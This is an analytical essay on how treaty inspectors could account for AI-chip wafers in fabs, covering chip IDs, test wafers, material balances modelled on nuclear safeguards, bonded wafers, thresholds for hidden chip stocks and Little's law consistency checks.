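*TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes the electronic chip ID, a number that the manufacturer burns into tiny fuses on the die during wafer testing. The ID typically encodes the lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector with access to the circuit board's test pins could read it without opening the chip's package, then look for that wafer in the fab's records. nacicankaya infers that TSMC has such identifiers and records, but has no confirmation from the company.

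nacicankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records each time it adds a batch. Anybody who later altered an entry would change the fingerprint, so the tampering would show, and the records themselves could stay secret. This would protect true entries from later changes, but it would do nothing about a chip that the fab never entered. nacicankaya considers secret production before governments had a reason to want it a somewhat contrived threat. That seems fair for past production. Once a treaty is in force, however, a government that wants undeclared chips has a reason to keep them out of the records from the start.

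### Wafers that never become products

Every fab also runs non-product wafers, which it does not intend to sell. The terms for them overlap, and "test wafer" is often the general name for a wafer used to check a machine or try out a process. Staff run a monitor wafer through a step to measure the result, such as film thickness or the number of stray particles. A dummy wafer fills an empty position in a machine that needs a full load, or prepares a chamber before product wafers enter it.

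Non-product wafers are a possible weak point in the accounts. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) reports that modern fabs at the time moved product wafers automatically and tracked many of them individually, but handled non-product wafers manually with minimal tracking. An industry group that wanted to cut the cost of non-product wafers recommended giving both types the same kind of identifier, software and transport. Newer fabs may well have followed this advice. But non-product wafers are almost the same quality as production wafers, so an operator with a loosely tracked stock could use some to make undeclared chips. A treaty that exempted non-product wafers from the accounts would leave that stock unmonitored.

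Little public evidence shows what share of all wafers are test wafers. When a reader asked in 2024 about the normal ratio of test wafers to wafers for sale, INFICON replied that it had not studied the question. MarketPublishers' *Global Test Wafers Market Growth 2026-2032*, an advertisement for a market-research report, puts worldwide sales of test wafers at about $1.8 billion in 2025. This figure is a poor basis for estimating their share because fabs use both new and reclaimed test wafers, as SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* explains, and the two differ in price.

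"Share" could also mean a share of purchases or of use. If a fab buys 1,000 test wafers and runs each one five times, its purchasing records show 1,000 wafers, but its machines perform 5,000 wafer runs. To reconcile the two, an inspector would need to know how often the fab reuses its test wafers.

### What a reported total can mean

An honest fab can report quite different numbers for the same production, depending partly on when it records a wafer start. It could do so when blank wafers leave the store, when the manufacturing execution system (MES) creates the lot, or when the first machine begins work. If wafers spend three days between the store and the first machine, a fab that starts 10,000 a week has about 4,300 in between. These count as work in progress if the fab records starts at the store, and as raw material if it records them at the first machine.

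The choice of booking point has little effect on a fab's yearly starts as long as the fab keeps to it, but changing it can make the count wrong. Suppose a fab has booked starts at the first machine and switches on Monday to booking them when wafers leave the store. If 4,300 wafers are between the two points that morning, neither rule ever counts them, because they have already left the store but have not reached the machine. An agreement would have to specify the booking point and require a physical count whenever a fab moved it.

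Differences in coverage and units can be even larger. *The chip landscape*, an OECD analysis of the world's fabs, uses "wafer starts per month" to mean the maximum number of wafers a fab can process, not the number it actually starts. It also converts every figure to equivalents of 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so 1,000 of the larger wafers appear as 2,250.

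TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025), by contrast, counts 300 mm wafers as they are. Its projected 10 million a month would be 22.5 million in the OECD's unit. For the invented fab with 10,000 starts a week, the possible monthly figures look like this:

| What the figure covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| Product wafers actually started | 43,300 |
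| The same, plus one non-product wafer for every ten product wafers | 47,700 |
| Capacity, if the product starts use 90% of it | 48,100 |
| Product wafers started, in 200 mm equivalents | 97,500 |

The 10% share for non-product wafers and the 90% capacity utilization are assumptions. A hidden surplus of 200 wafers a week would add about 870 a month, much less than the difference between the first row and any of the lower three. Inspectors could find such a surplus by comparing a fab's declaration with a published capacity figure only if they knew exactly what each number included. The OECD's totals also include research and pilot lines, which make up 145 of its 1,433 fabs, and many of its underlying figures are estimates by commercial data providers.

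### How often are the records wrong?

Chip makers seem to publish very little about the accuracy of their wafer records. RFID Journal's *German Semiconductor Maker Tracks Production With RFID, Ultrasound* (2007) describes how Infineon replaced pen and paper with electronic tags in fabs where workers still carried lots between production areas. The tags showed the position of each lot box to within half a metre and displayed instructions for the next step. Readers on the machines checked that the right lot had arrived. The article reports fewer processing errors but gives no rate before or after the change. Processing errors also differ from counting errors, because a lot sent to the wrong machine may be ruined without changing the number of wafers.

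Lasting errors in the count of product wafers are probably rare in an automated fab. A lot that goes through 1,000 steps in 12 weeks completes about 12 steps a day, and many of these include a new slot-map check. These checks should reveal a wafer missing from its slot within a day or so, unless the lot is on hold. Errors are more likely to persist where people handle wafers outside this routine. Siemens also warns that data can go missing when a lot splits.

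Even a very low error rate would matter to inspectors. If one wafer in 10,000 had a wrong record, the invented fab would have about one unexplained discrepancy a week. An operator diverting single wafers could blame each loss on the software. Inspectors would need to know the fab's normal rate of such errors to judge whether that explanation was plausible.

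## What would a material balance for a fab look like?

A fab could draw up the same kind of balance as a nuclear plant, counting wafers instead of kilograms of nuclear material. Its manufacturing execution system (MES) already records most of the wafer movements. An agreement would have to specify which movements belong in the account, and where the account begins and ends.

### The terms and their records

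The number of wafers that should be on the line at the end of a period is

expected WIP = opening WIP + starts + part-processed wafers received − wafers out − scrap − part-processed wafers sent away

The discrepancy is the expected work in progress (WIP) minus the WIP that a count finds. It is the fab's equivalent of the material unaccounted for (MUF) in a nuclear plant. Each term has its own record and its own place to check it:

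| Term | Fab's record | Where an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening WIP | Wafer list from the last physical count | On the line, during that count |
| Starts | Start transactions, with each wafer's code | Where staff load blank wafers into FOUPs |
| Part-processed wafers received | Delivery note and the sender's lot history | Receiving dock, or the end of a track from another building |
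| Wafers out | Closing transactions after the electrical test | Exit towards die testing and packaging |
| Scrap | Scrap transactions, with step and reason | Scrap store |
| Part-processed wafers sent away | Transfer transactions and delivery note | Shipping dock or track |
| Closing WIP | MES list of open lots | On the line, during the new count |

In nuclear plants, inspectors also compare the accounts with the operating records, which show what the equipment did. A fab's operating records are its machine logs. If the account shows that a lot started on Monday, some machine should have processed it within days. A lot that has a start entry or a machine history, but not both, would need an explanation.

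Scrap needs its own rule because a scrapped wafer may stay in the building for weeks. The IAEA has a category for waste containing nuclear material that an operator cannot recover for now but keeps in storage. The waste leaves the plant's inventory but remains under safeguards. A treaty could treat scrapped wafers the same way, moving them from work in process to a separate scrap account until an inspector has seen them or watched their destruction. Otherwise an operator could record good wafers as scrap and keep processing them.

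### Closing the balance for one quarter

The invented fab in these examples starts 10,000 product wafers a week, takes 12 weeks to finish one and scraps 2% of them. In 13 weeks it starts 130,000 wafers. At a steady rate, 127,400 leave as finished wafers and 2,600 become scrap. The line holds 118,800 wafers, a little less than 12 weeks' starts because the fab has already scrapped some of them. The balance is therefore

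118,800 + 130,000 − 127,400 − 2,600 = 118,800

If inspectors also count 118,800 wafers, the discrepancy is zero.

The opening and closing figures are equal only because production is steady and no part-processed wafers enter or leave the fab. Suppose the fab also received 500 part-processed wafers from a sister plant during the quarter and sent 200 to another. The expected closing WIP would then be 119,100, and a count of 118,800 would mean 300 wafers were missing.

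All the records also have to stop at the same moment. About 58 finished wafers leave this fab every hour. If staff count the wafers on the line at midnight but the output record runs until eight the next morning, about 470 wafers are counted twice, once on the line and once as output, which creates a false surplus. An operator with 470 undeclared wafers on the line could close the output record eight hours early to make the balance look normal.

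American customs law already requires a very similar balance in foreign-trade zones, where companies can process imported goods before paying duty on them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Accountability for merchandise in a zone*, a zone's operator must identify goods by lot number or another unique identifier. Its records must show the opening balance, receipts, removals, adjustments, destruction, scrap and the balance on hand. The operator must also count all the stock at least once a year, unless it counts parts of the stock in continuous rotation.

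At least two chip makers have applied to operate under these rules. The Foreign-Trade Zones Board's *Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) 75* (2022) describes an application for TSMC's Arizona plant. It lists raw, doped and reclaimed silicon wafers among the imported materials, and semiconductor wafers as the finished product. The board approved that application in *Foreign-Trade Zone (FTZ) 75; Authorization of Production Activity* (2023) and Intel's application for its Ohio site in *Foreign Trade Zone (FTZ) 138; Authorization of Production Activity* (2023).

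These rules make it harder to argue that a wafer balance would be an unheard-of burden on a fab. They are weak evidence that a balance would catch a determined cheat, because their purpose is to collect duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Annual reconciliation* lets the operator keep its yearly balance on file and send Customs only a signed statement that the balance is accurate, unless Customs asks for more.

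### Shortages and surpluses

Suppose the inspectors find 118,700 wafers instead of 118,800. The shortage of 100 could mean somebody removed declared wafers from the fab without recording it. It could also mean staff broke 100 wafers and forgot to enter them as scrap, entered four lots twice at the start, or overlooked a storage rack during the count.

If the inspectors instead find 118,900, the fab may have started 100 wafers without declaring them. The surplus could also have an innocent explanation. Staff may have recorded wafers as scrap but left them on the line, or the previous count may have missed some.

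Nuclear inspectors look mainly for shortages, because they want to control the plutonium or uranium itself, and a state that wants it for a bomb has to remove it from the accounted stock. A fab makes the controlled product from blank wafers, which are ordinary industrial goods. An operator can therefore cheat by adding a wafer as well as by removing one, so inspectors have to take surpluses as seriously as shortages.

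Inspectors should also report missing and undeclared wafers separately, as the customs rules do with positive and negative adjustments, so that one figure doesn't cancel the other. If an operator removes 100 declared wafers and has 100 undeclared ones on the line, the count is still 118,800. Comparing wafer codes against the list would reveal both problems, because 100 listed codes would have no wafer and 100 wafers would not be listed.

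An operator could defeat this comparison by copying the codes of the removed wafers onto the undeclared ones, but the replacements would also have to be at the same stage of processing as the wafers they replaced. If the MES shows a wafer in its tenth week of processing but the wafer has only a few layers, somebody has probably swapped it.

The customs rules also show that the right threshold depends on its purpose. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Shortages and overages*, an operator must promptly report a shortage of 1% or more of a lot, but only if at least $100 in duties and taxes would have been due on the missing goods. One wafer is 4% of a full lot, which meets the first condition. But TSMC's application listed its finished wafers as duty-free, so on those terms the operator would not have had to report a missing one promptly unless somebody suspected theft. The operator still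 has to record the shortage in its own books, with an exemption for some domestic goods. For a surplus, the rules give the person entitled to import the goods five days to apply for their admission to the zone or enter them through customs. That suits a tax authority, which wants the goods recorded, but a treaty inspector would first want to know how the extra wafers got there.

### Wafers that come and go between counts

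A wafer that enters and leaves unrecorded between two counts creates neither a shortage nor a surplus. If *u* wafers do so in the example quarter, the number on the line at the end is

118,800 + (130,000 + *u*) − (127,400 + *u*) − 2,600 = 118,800

The *u* cancels, whether it is 5 or 5,000. The expected WIP is also 118,800, because the hidden wafers never appeared in the records.

The fab's long cycle time limits this method. With 13 weeks between counts and 12 weeks to finish a wafer, a hidden lot has to start within a week of the first count to be gone before the second. A fab that added 200 hidden wafers every week throughout the quarter would have roughly 2,400 of them on the line when the inspectors returned. It could start more hidden wafers in the first week, but the sudden increase would lengthen the queues at its machines. It could also give the hidden lots priority. If they finished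 in eight weeks instead of 12, the fab would have five weeks to start them instead of one.

Inspectors can reduce the opportunity by checking between the main counts. The IAEA does interim inventory verifications for this reason, and checks material as it moves within a plant, for example by sampling fuel pellets where staff load them into rods. In a fab, an inspector could arrive unannounced, pick FOUPs waiting at a lithography machine and compare their wafers with the declared list. The exit monitoring that Baker proposes would address the same weakness, because it could catch a hidden wafer leaving the fab even if no count had found it on the line.

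A separate account for blank wafers would help too. The opening stock plus deliveries, minus the blanks issued to production, should equal the blanks left in the store. If the operator takes 200 blanks for a hidden batch, the store will still be 200 short after the finished wafers have left the fab.

The store and the production line need separate accounts, though. While the hidden batch is on the line, the store has a shortage of 200 wafers and the line has a surplus of 200, which would cancel out in a single account. The operator could also explain the missing blanks as test wafers, so test wafers need their own account, with an entry whenever a wafer changes category. The operator could also buy blanks without declaring them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor "key inputs" to chip production as well as the plants, and blank wafers are an obvious candidate.

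### Connected buildings

The balance works only if inspectors know every route by which wafers can enter or leave the area it covers. For example, a wafer bridge connects two SMIC fabs. SemiAnalysis suspects that they share work over it, although only the fab that makes advanced chips was on the Entity List, the US government's list of customers subject to export restrictions.

Suppose a treaty covered only the building that makes advanced chips. SMIC could start an undeclared wafer next door, send it over the bridge to the covered building for the steps that need special machines, and then bring it back. Quarterly counts would almost never find this wafer, because it would spend only a few days in the covered building instead of 12 weeks.

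If the treaty covered both buildings but gave each its own account, every crossing would need two matching entries, a transfer out of one building and a receipt in the other. If each wafer in the example fab crossed to the second building and back once, there would be about 20,000 crossings a week, or 260,000 a quarter. With one recording error per 10,000 crossings, inspectors would have 26 discrepancies to investigate each quarter, and each might appear as a shortage in one building and a surplus in the other.

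A single account covering both buildings avoids this, because a wafer crossing the bridge stays in the account. IAEA rules allow a similar solution, even for balance areas at separate sites, if it meets the agency's verification needs. A discrepancy would no longer show which building to search, but that seems acceptable for two fabs that work as one production line.

US export controls have moved in the same direction. A new rule in the Federal Register (2024), published in December, about five weeks after the SemiAnalysis report, still counts each building as a separate facility. But if chip production can run across connected buildings and one of them makes advanced chips, the rule presumes that the other does too. An equipment supplier that wants the second building treated separately has to seek a Commerce Department opinion to show that no advanced production takes place there. A treaty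 could likewise put connected buildings in one account unless the operator proved that wafers could not pass between them.

Wafers could also move between buildings that aren't physically connected. SemiAnalysis also describes Pengjin, a company that isn't on the Entity List, building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that is. Staff could carry sealed pods of wafers across the road. A rule about connected buildings wouldn't cover this, so a treaty would also need to include nearby plants under common control, or at least require inspection of what passes between them.

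When plants are far apart, separate accounts make more sense. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document each transfer and storage of components along the chip supply chain, and these records could include part-processed wafers. The agreement would have to state when a wafer passes from one plant's account to the other's. Otherwise, if 500 wafers are on a lorry on the night of the count, the sender may have already subtracted them before the receiver has added them, leaving them out of both accounts.

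### When two wafers become one

Counting wafers is simple as long as each one remains a separate object, but wafer bonding joins two face to face. Some image sensors, for example, combine a wafer of light-sensitive pixels with a wafer of logic circuits. If a fab starts 1,000 of each and bonds them in pairs, it ends up with 1,000 bonded pairs from 2,000 starts. Unless the account records the bonding, it will show 1,000 wafers missing.

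This problem will soon be routine with AI chips. In a conventional chip, power wires and signal wires share limited space on the same side of the wafer. Backside power delivery moves the power wires to the other side. The fab builds the transistors and signal wires as usual, then bonds that face to a second wafer, called a carrier, for support. It turns the pair over, removes nearly all the original silicon and builds the power wires on the newly exposed side. The carrier normally stays attached and becomes part of the finished chip.

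TSMC's first process of this kind is A16. The company expects to begin volume production around the end of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (IT之家, 2026). Nvidia is reportedly the first customer, for its Feynman AI processors. The benefits are greatest in large chips that use a lot of power, so for now only AI companies have much need for the process. Intel is already shipping chips with backside power (Sean, 2026, *Backside Power Delivery, Explained*). *TSMC, Intel, and Samsung battle over backside power delivery below 2nm* (Fan, 2026) reports that Samsung is investing heavily in it too. The wafers that are most important to count under a treaty may therefore soon be bonded ones.

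If the example fab bonds 1,000 product wafers to carriers, the figures change as follows:

| | Before bonding | After bonding |
|---|---|---|
| Unbonded product wafers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Unused carriers | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bonded wafers | 0 | 1,000 |
| Separate objects | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Product wafers, bonded or not | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The simplest solution is to track carriers in an account separate from product wafers. Bonding then leaves the number of product wafers unchanged and reduces the stock of carriers by 1,000. When both wafers carry circuits, as in the image sensor, both are in the product account, so the balance needs a term that subtracts one wafer for each bonded pair.

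The balance should include carriers even though they hold no circuits. A fab that used backside power for all its products would need nearly as many carriers as product wafers, or close to 10,000 a week in the example. If the carriers' silicon were good enough, an operator could make undeclared chips on some of them.

The joining entry also has to link the wafer's code to the carrier's code. The standard T7 code is on the back of the wafer, in the silicon that the fab removes after bonding, so an inspector may later find only the carrier's code. Without the link, a check against the original list would show 1,000 missing wafers and 1,000 unexpected ones.

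Nuclear accounting has a precedent for this, which the IAEA calls rebatching. When an operator renames a batch or moves all its material into another, it reports a decrease in the old batch and an equal increase in the new one at the same time, so the plant's total stays the same. When a fab bonds a product wafer to a carrier wafer, it could likewise close the entry under the product wafer's code and open one under the carrier's, with a reference to the original. Some processes use a temporary carrier, which supports the wafer during thinning and is then removed for reuse. In those cases, the fab needs to make a second entry when the two wafers separate.

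Permanent carriers would give inspectors another way to check production, because each bonded wafer uses one up. If the fab declares 10,000 bonded wafers but makes 10,200, its carrier store will be 200 short, even after the extra wafers have left the building. To keep both stores in balance, the operator would need two undeclared blanks, instead of one, for every hidden wafer.

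## How many undeclared wafers would matter?

A wafer balance might show that 200 wafers are missing or surplus, but a treaty would have to define how large a discrepancy is serious. Nuclear inspectors compare a loss with the "significant quantity", roughly the material needed for one bomb. The equivalent for fabs would start from a number of AI chips that no government should be able to hide, and convert that number into wafers.

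### From chips to wafers

The conversion depends on how many whole dies fit on a wafer and what share of them work, which is the die yield. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses the standard formula for the first:

dies per wafer = π(D/2)²/A − πD/√(2A)

D is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, which allows for the incomplete dies at the edge. The result is rounded down.

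NVIDIA (2022) gives the area of its H100 die as 814 square millimetres. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or 63 whole dies. Assuming 60% of them work, each wafer yields about 38 good dies. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s would then take about 2,600 finished wafers, or 0.5% of the 520,000 that the example fab starts in a year. A stock of 10,000 would take about 260 wafers, or eleven lots. The operator would have to start slightly more wafers than this, because the fab scraps 2%.

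The example fab starts 260 wafers, enough for 10,000 chips, in less than five hours. Spread over a year, that would be five extra wafers a week. A surplus of 200 wafers a week would produce nearly 400,000 chips a year.

The formula is approximate, and *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (de Vries, 2005) gives coefficients that bring such formulas closer to the exact count. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) lists 72 H100 dies per wafer, well above 63. The count is lower under the stricter method in *CATCH* (2025), a cost model that shrinks the wafer to exclude its unusable rim and enlarges each die to include the lanes where the saw cuts. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports an estimate, made from a photograph, that the H100 measures about 823 square millimetres with those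 lanes included. With that area and an assumed rim of 3 mm, the formula gives 59. 100,000 chips therefore need roughly 2,300 wafers at 72 dies per wafer, or 2,800 at 59.

Yield makes a bigger difference. The simplest model, which *SIAM* (2021) uses, assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random and that a single one ruins a die:

yield = e^(−D₀A)

where D₀ is the number of defects per unit of area. A 60% yield for the H100 implies about 0.06 defects per square centimetre. With the same defects, a die of 400 square millimetres would have a yield of 78%. The wafer would hold 143 of these smaller dies and about 111 would work, so halving the die's size nearly triples the number of good ones. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) uses a formula that also allows for defects to cluster, which spoils fewer dies for the same average density.

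AI chips don't need to be perfect, however. The H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia enables only 132 of them in one version and 114 in another, so it can sell dies in which some blocks are faulty. A government short of computing power could accept dies that Nvidia would throw away. Inspectors should therefore assume a high yield when they work out how many wafers matter. Making 100,000 H100s takes about 1,800 wafers at a 90% yield and 5,300 at 30%. Some fabs may be closer to 30%, as SemiAnalysis reported rumours in 2024 that China's yields on large, high-performance dies were poor. But a threshold based on a poor yield would become too high as the fab improved.

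### Processors with two dies

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest design. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* (2026) reported that the company's Rubin processor was in full production by June 2026, with large volumes due in the fourth quarter, and that demand for the previous generation, Blackwell, remained heavy. Each Rubin package contains two compute dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) puts each die at around 800 square millimetres, close to the maximum of 858 (26 by 33 mm) that a standard lithography machine can expose at once.

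At that size the formula gives 64 whole dies. With a 60% yield, about 38 work, enough for 19 processors with two dies each. A stock of 100,000 Rubins would need about 5,200 wafers, and 10,000 would need 520, or 21 lots. The yield stays at 60%, rather than falling to 60% of 60%, as long as the manufacturer tests the dies first and packages only good ones together. But each package that fails during assembly wastes two good dies. If 5% fail, the 100,000 Rubins would need about 5,500 wafers. These figures cover only the main compute dies, so Rubin's smaller communication dies would have to be counted separately.

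A treaty would have to define "processor." *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) recounts that Nvidia first named its Rubin rack NVL144 because it counted the compute dies, then changed the name to NVL72 because the rack holds 72 packages. A limit of 100,000 "GPUs" could mean 2,600 wafers if it counts dies, or 5,200 if it counts packages. Cerebras, another chip designer, makes a single processor from a whole wafer, so a limit on the number of chips would count each Cerebras wafer as one.

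Counting computing power avoids this problem. The draft treaty of November 2025 uses the H100-equivalent, which Scher and colleagues define as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or a "total processing performance" of 15,824. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. The two measures agree for the H100, since 989 × 16 = 15,824, and also for Blackwell.

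For Rubin they don't, because Nvidia improved its speed on short numbers far more than on long ones. Chu and colleagues give 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which makes a total processing performance of 140,000, or 8.8 H100-equivalents. On 16-bit numbers they put Rubin at about 1.6 times Blackwell, which works out at roughly four H100-equivalents. At a 60% yield, and assuming dies of 800 square millimetres for Blackwell too, the results are:

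| Processor | Working processors per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 processors | H100-equivalents per processor | Wafers for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 38 | 2,600 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Blackwell | 19 | 5,200 | 2.5 | 2,100 |
| Rubin, by 16-bit speed | 19 | 5,200 | 4 | 1,300 |
| Rubin, by 4-bit speed | 19 | 5,200 | 8.8 | 590 |

If negotiators had set a limit of 2,600 wafers when the H100 was new, that limit would now allow up to four times as much computing power. They would need to recalculate the limit for each generation of chips.

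### Candidate thresholds

The draft treaty requires monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Seventeen H100s come from less than half a wafer. Two Rubins exceed the limit when measured by 4-bit speed, and their four dies are about a tenth of the working dies from one wafer.

The limit of 16 is based on how long a small cluster would need to train a model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working on 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, above which the draft requires training to be approved and monitored, and two years to reach 10²⁴, above which it bans training. The limit also spares hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft allows smaller groups of chips to stay outside monitored sites, but the limit was not meant as a goal for fab inspectors. A separate rule for fabs requires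 every new AI chip to be tracked, so no number of undeclared wafers is acceptable.

A rule can forbid every undeclared wafer while inspectors concentrate on losses above a certain size. The table below extends the draft's calculation to larger stocks, assuming that the chips work together without losing efficiency:

| Hidden H100s | Wafers | Share of the example fab's annual starts | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
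|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.5 | 0.0001% | 23 months |
| 1,000 | 26 | 0.005% | 12 days |
| 5,000 | 130 | 0.03% | 2.3 days |
| 10,000 | 260 | 0.05% | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 2,600 | 0.5% | 3 hours |

One way to choose among these is to ask which stocks other methods would miss. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. On that reasoning, wafer accounts would matter most for losses of fewer than 10,000 chips, because a larger stock would probably be found once installed.

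But a government could spread its chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips could fill 20 such sites, each too small for satellites to find reliably. This is a reason for the accounts to cover large losses as well, and to add up small ones over time.

Detecting 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents per country seems a reasonable starting goal. That much computing power is near the lower limit of what satellites reliably find, and it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, which the draft puts at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, in three or four days. Meeting the goal would mean finding 260 wafers of H100s, or between 59 and 130 wafers of Rubins, which is only three to six lots.

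Industry analysts may not consider such quantities large. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had obtained thousands of advanced wafers from TSMC through other Chinese firms, and called this a relatively low volume compared with Huawei's domestic production. If the dies were the size of an H100 and 60% worked, each thousand wafers would have given Huawei 38,000 chips. Wafer accounts would probably not have helped, because the deception was about who the customer was, and TSMC had no reason to leave what it treated as ordinary orders out of its books.

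### Why there is no agreed figure

Nobody has an estimate for AI comparable to the one behind the significant quantity. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they call their own numbers guesses that need further study.

Even a good estimate would go out of date. Eight kilograms of plutonium will make the same bomb in ten years, but better training methods allow the same chips to produce more capable models. The draft tries to slow these improvements by restricting research, and lets its technical body revise the limit of 16, perhaps to eight. A figure in wafers would also go out of date as the chips themselves improve.

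How many undeclared wafers would matter also depends on the treaty's purpose. If it caps each side's computing power to keep a balance between rivals, 100,000 hidden chips may matter little, because they would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million such chips that Epoch AI estimated were in the world. If it bans large training runs and monitors all declared chips, the hidden chips' share of the total would not matter, because they might be the only ones in the world available for a banned run.

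Governments would also have to decide whether the figure applied to a fab or to a country, and over what period. A country with five fabs the size of the example could take 52 wafers from each, only 0.01% of each fab's production, and have enough for 10,000 H100s. Small annual losses also accumulate, because AI chips typically stay in use for a few years. At 260 wafers a year, a country would have about 40,000 hidden H100s after four years. If the count restarted from zero every January, it would never show that total.

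### How much time would inspectors have?

A hidden wafer is no use to anyone until its dies are in working computers. The draft treaty gives no times for the steps after the fab. As an illustration, suppose that testing and packaging take eight weeks, and that building the servers and installing them takes another four. With the example fab's 12-week cycle time, the time left before use depends on where the diversion happens:

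| What the operator diverts or hides | Weeks until the chips are in use |
|---|---|
| A blank wafer, at its start | 24 |
| A wafer halfway through the fab | 18 |
| A finished wafer | 12 |
| A packaged chip | 4 |

The IAEA's estimates for nuclear material follow the same pattern. If inspectors counted the line every six weeks, a wafer started just after one count would be halfway through the fab at the next, and they could find it with 18 weeks left. If the operator took a finished wafer just after a count, only six weeks would remain at the next one. Finished wafers and packaged chips would therefore need more frequent checks than the production line.

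Like the IAEA's estimates, these times assume that the government has prepared everything else in advance. Memory is probably the hardest part to prepare. Each H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and each Rubin uses eight, so 100,000 Rubins would need 800,000 stacks, and two or three companies dominate the market for them. Inspectors would gain time if the government had to obtain the stacks after the diversion, but not if it had already stockpiled them.

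Assembly is becoming faster too. Chu and colleagues report a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that a cable-free redesign cuts the assembly time of a Rubin compute tray, which holds four processors, from two hours to five minutes. A lack of buildings would not necessarily delay a government either. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that China could convert the power supply of aluminium plants for data centres in less than six months. If work on the site began when the first hidden wafer was started, it could finish at about the same time as the chips.

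Slow diversion gives inspectors more time to react but leaves fewer undeclared wafers for them to notice in any one count. At five wafers a week, the last of the 260 needed for 10,000 H100s would start a year after the first, and its chips would come into use nearly six months later. But the government could begin with its first 1,000 chips, which would be ready about 30 weeks after the first hidden start and could exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations 12 days later.

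## Can starts, work in progress and output be checked against one another?

An inspector can check some of a fab's figures on paper before counting any wafers. Little's law, a formula from queueing theory, relates the number of wafers a fab starts, the number on its line and the time they spend there. If a fab reports all three, a false figure may not fit the other two. The check takes almost no effort, but it would have to be sensitive to small amounts. In the example fab, a hidden stream of 1% of starts comes to 5,200 wafers a year, 20 times the 260 needed for 10,000 H100s.

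### Why the three figures are linked

For a fab, Little's law is

average WIP = start rate × average stay

where the average stay covers every wafer, including those that end as scrap. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, use a fab as one of their examples. It starts 1,000 wafers a day and has 45,000 in process on average, so a wafer must spend 45 days there on average.

To see why, suppose someone counts the wafers on the line every day and adds up the counts to get a total in wafer-days. Adding up the days each wafer spent on the line gives the same total, because every wafer present on a given day adds one to that day's count and one day to its own stay. Dividing the total by the number of days gives the average WIP, and dividing it by the number of wafers gives the average stay. The average WIP therefore equals the average stay multiplied by wafers per day, which is the start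 rate. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a shorter explanation, which is that an item in a queue is also waiting.

The argument doesn't depend on how many machines the fab has, in what order it processes lots or whether it starts the same number every week. Little and Graves call the law a tautology and note that nobody needs to test it with data from a factory floor. If a fab's complete records don't satisfy the law, an inspector can therefore conclude that they contain an error, because no unusual event in production could cause the mismatch.

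### Short reporting periods

The simplest proof of Little's law assumes that the system is empty at the start and end of the period, as a supermarket is when it opens and closes each day. A working fab is never empty. With a 12-week cycle time and a 13-week quarter, most of the wafers that leave in a quarter started in the previous one. Little and Graves say that the law still holds approximately over a long enough period if the WIP is about the same at both ends and the average age of the wafers on the line is neither rising nor falling.

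Little also proves an exact version of his law for any period, but it counts the opening stock as arrivals and includes only the time that wafers spend on the line within the period. In the example fab's quarter, 118,800 wafers are on the line at the beginning and 130,000 more start. These 248,800 wafers spend an average of 6.2 weeks each on the line during the 13 weeks. Because this average excludes time outside the quarter, it is not the time the fab takes to process a wafer.

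For an inspector with access to start dates, a more convenient correction uses the wafers' ages:

average WIP × length of period = total stay of the wafers that left + total age of the closing WIP − total age of the opening WIP

The second-to-last term adds time for wafers that have not left yet, and the last term removes time that wafers spent on the line before the period began. In a steady quarter, these two terms cancel. The example fab then finishes 127,400 wafers after 12 weeks each and scraps 2,600 after six weeks each, a total of 1,544,400 wafer-weeks. Dividing by 13 weeks gives an average WIP of 118,800. *Mean Flowtime and Inventory in Production Systems* (2004) also derives a version of the law for finite periods, so that managers can exactly reconcile average stock with time in the system.

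The WIP in the formula has to be an average over time. In the fab that Little and Graves describe, WIP varies between 40,000 and 50,000, so using a single day's figure could give a stay of anything from 40 to 50 days. INFICON reports that some charts in its FabTime software once plotted the WIP at the start of each period, and that it switched them to averages in 2011 to reduce this kind of distortion. A treaty that used the law would therefore need daily WIP totals as well as the opening and closing stock.

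### Correcting for scrap

Scrapped wafers leave the fab early, which lowers the average time wafers spend there. FabTime (2000), then an independent software company, gives the example of a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a week and takes four weeks to finish one. Multiplying the two gives 20,000 wafers in process, but the correct figure is 17,500 if the average stay of all wafers, including scrapped ones, is 3.5 weeks.

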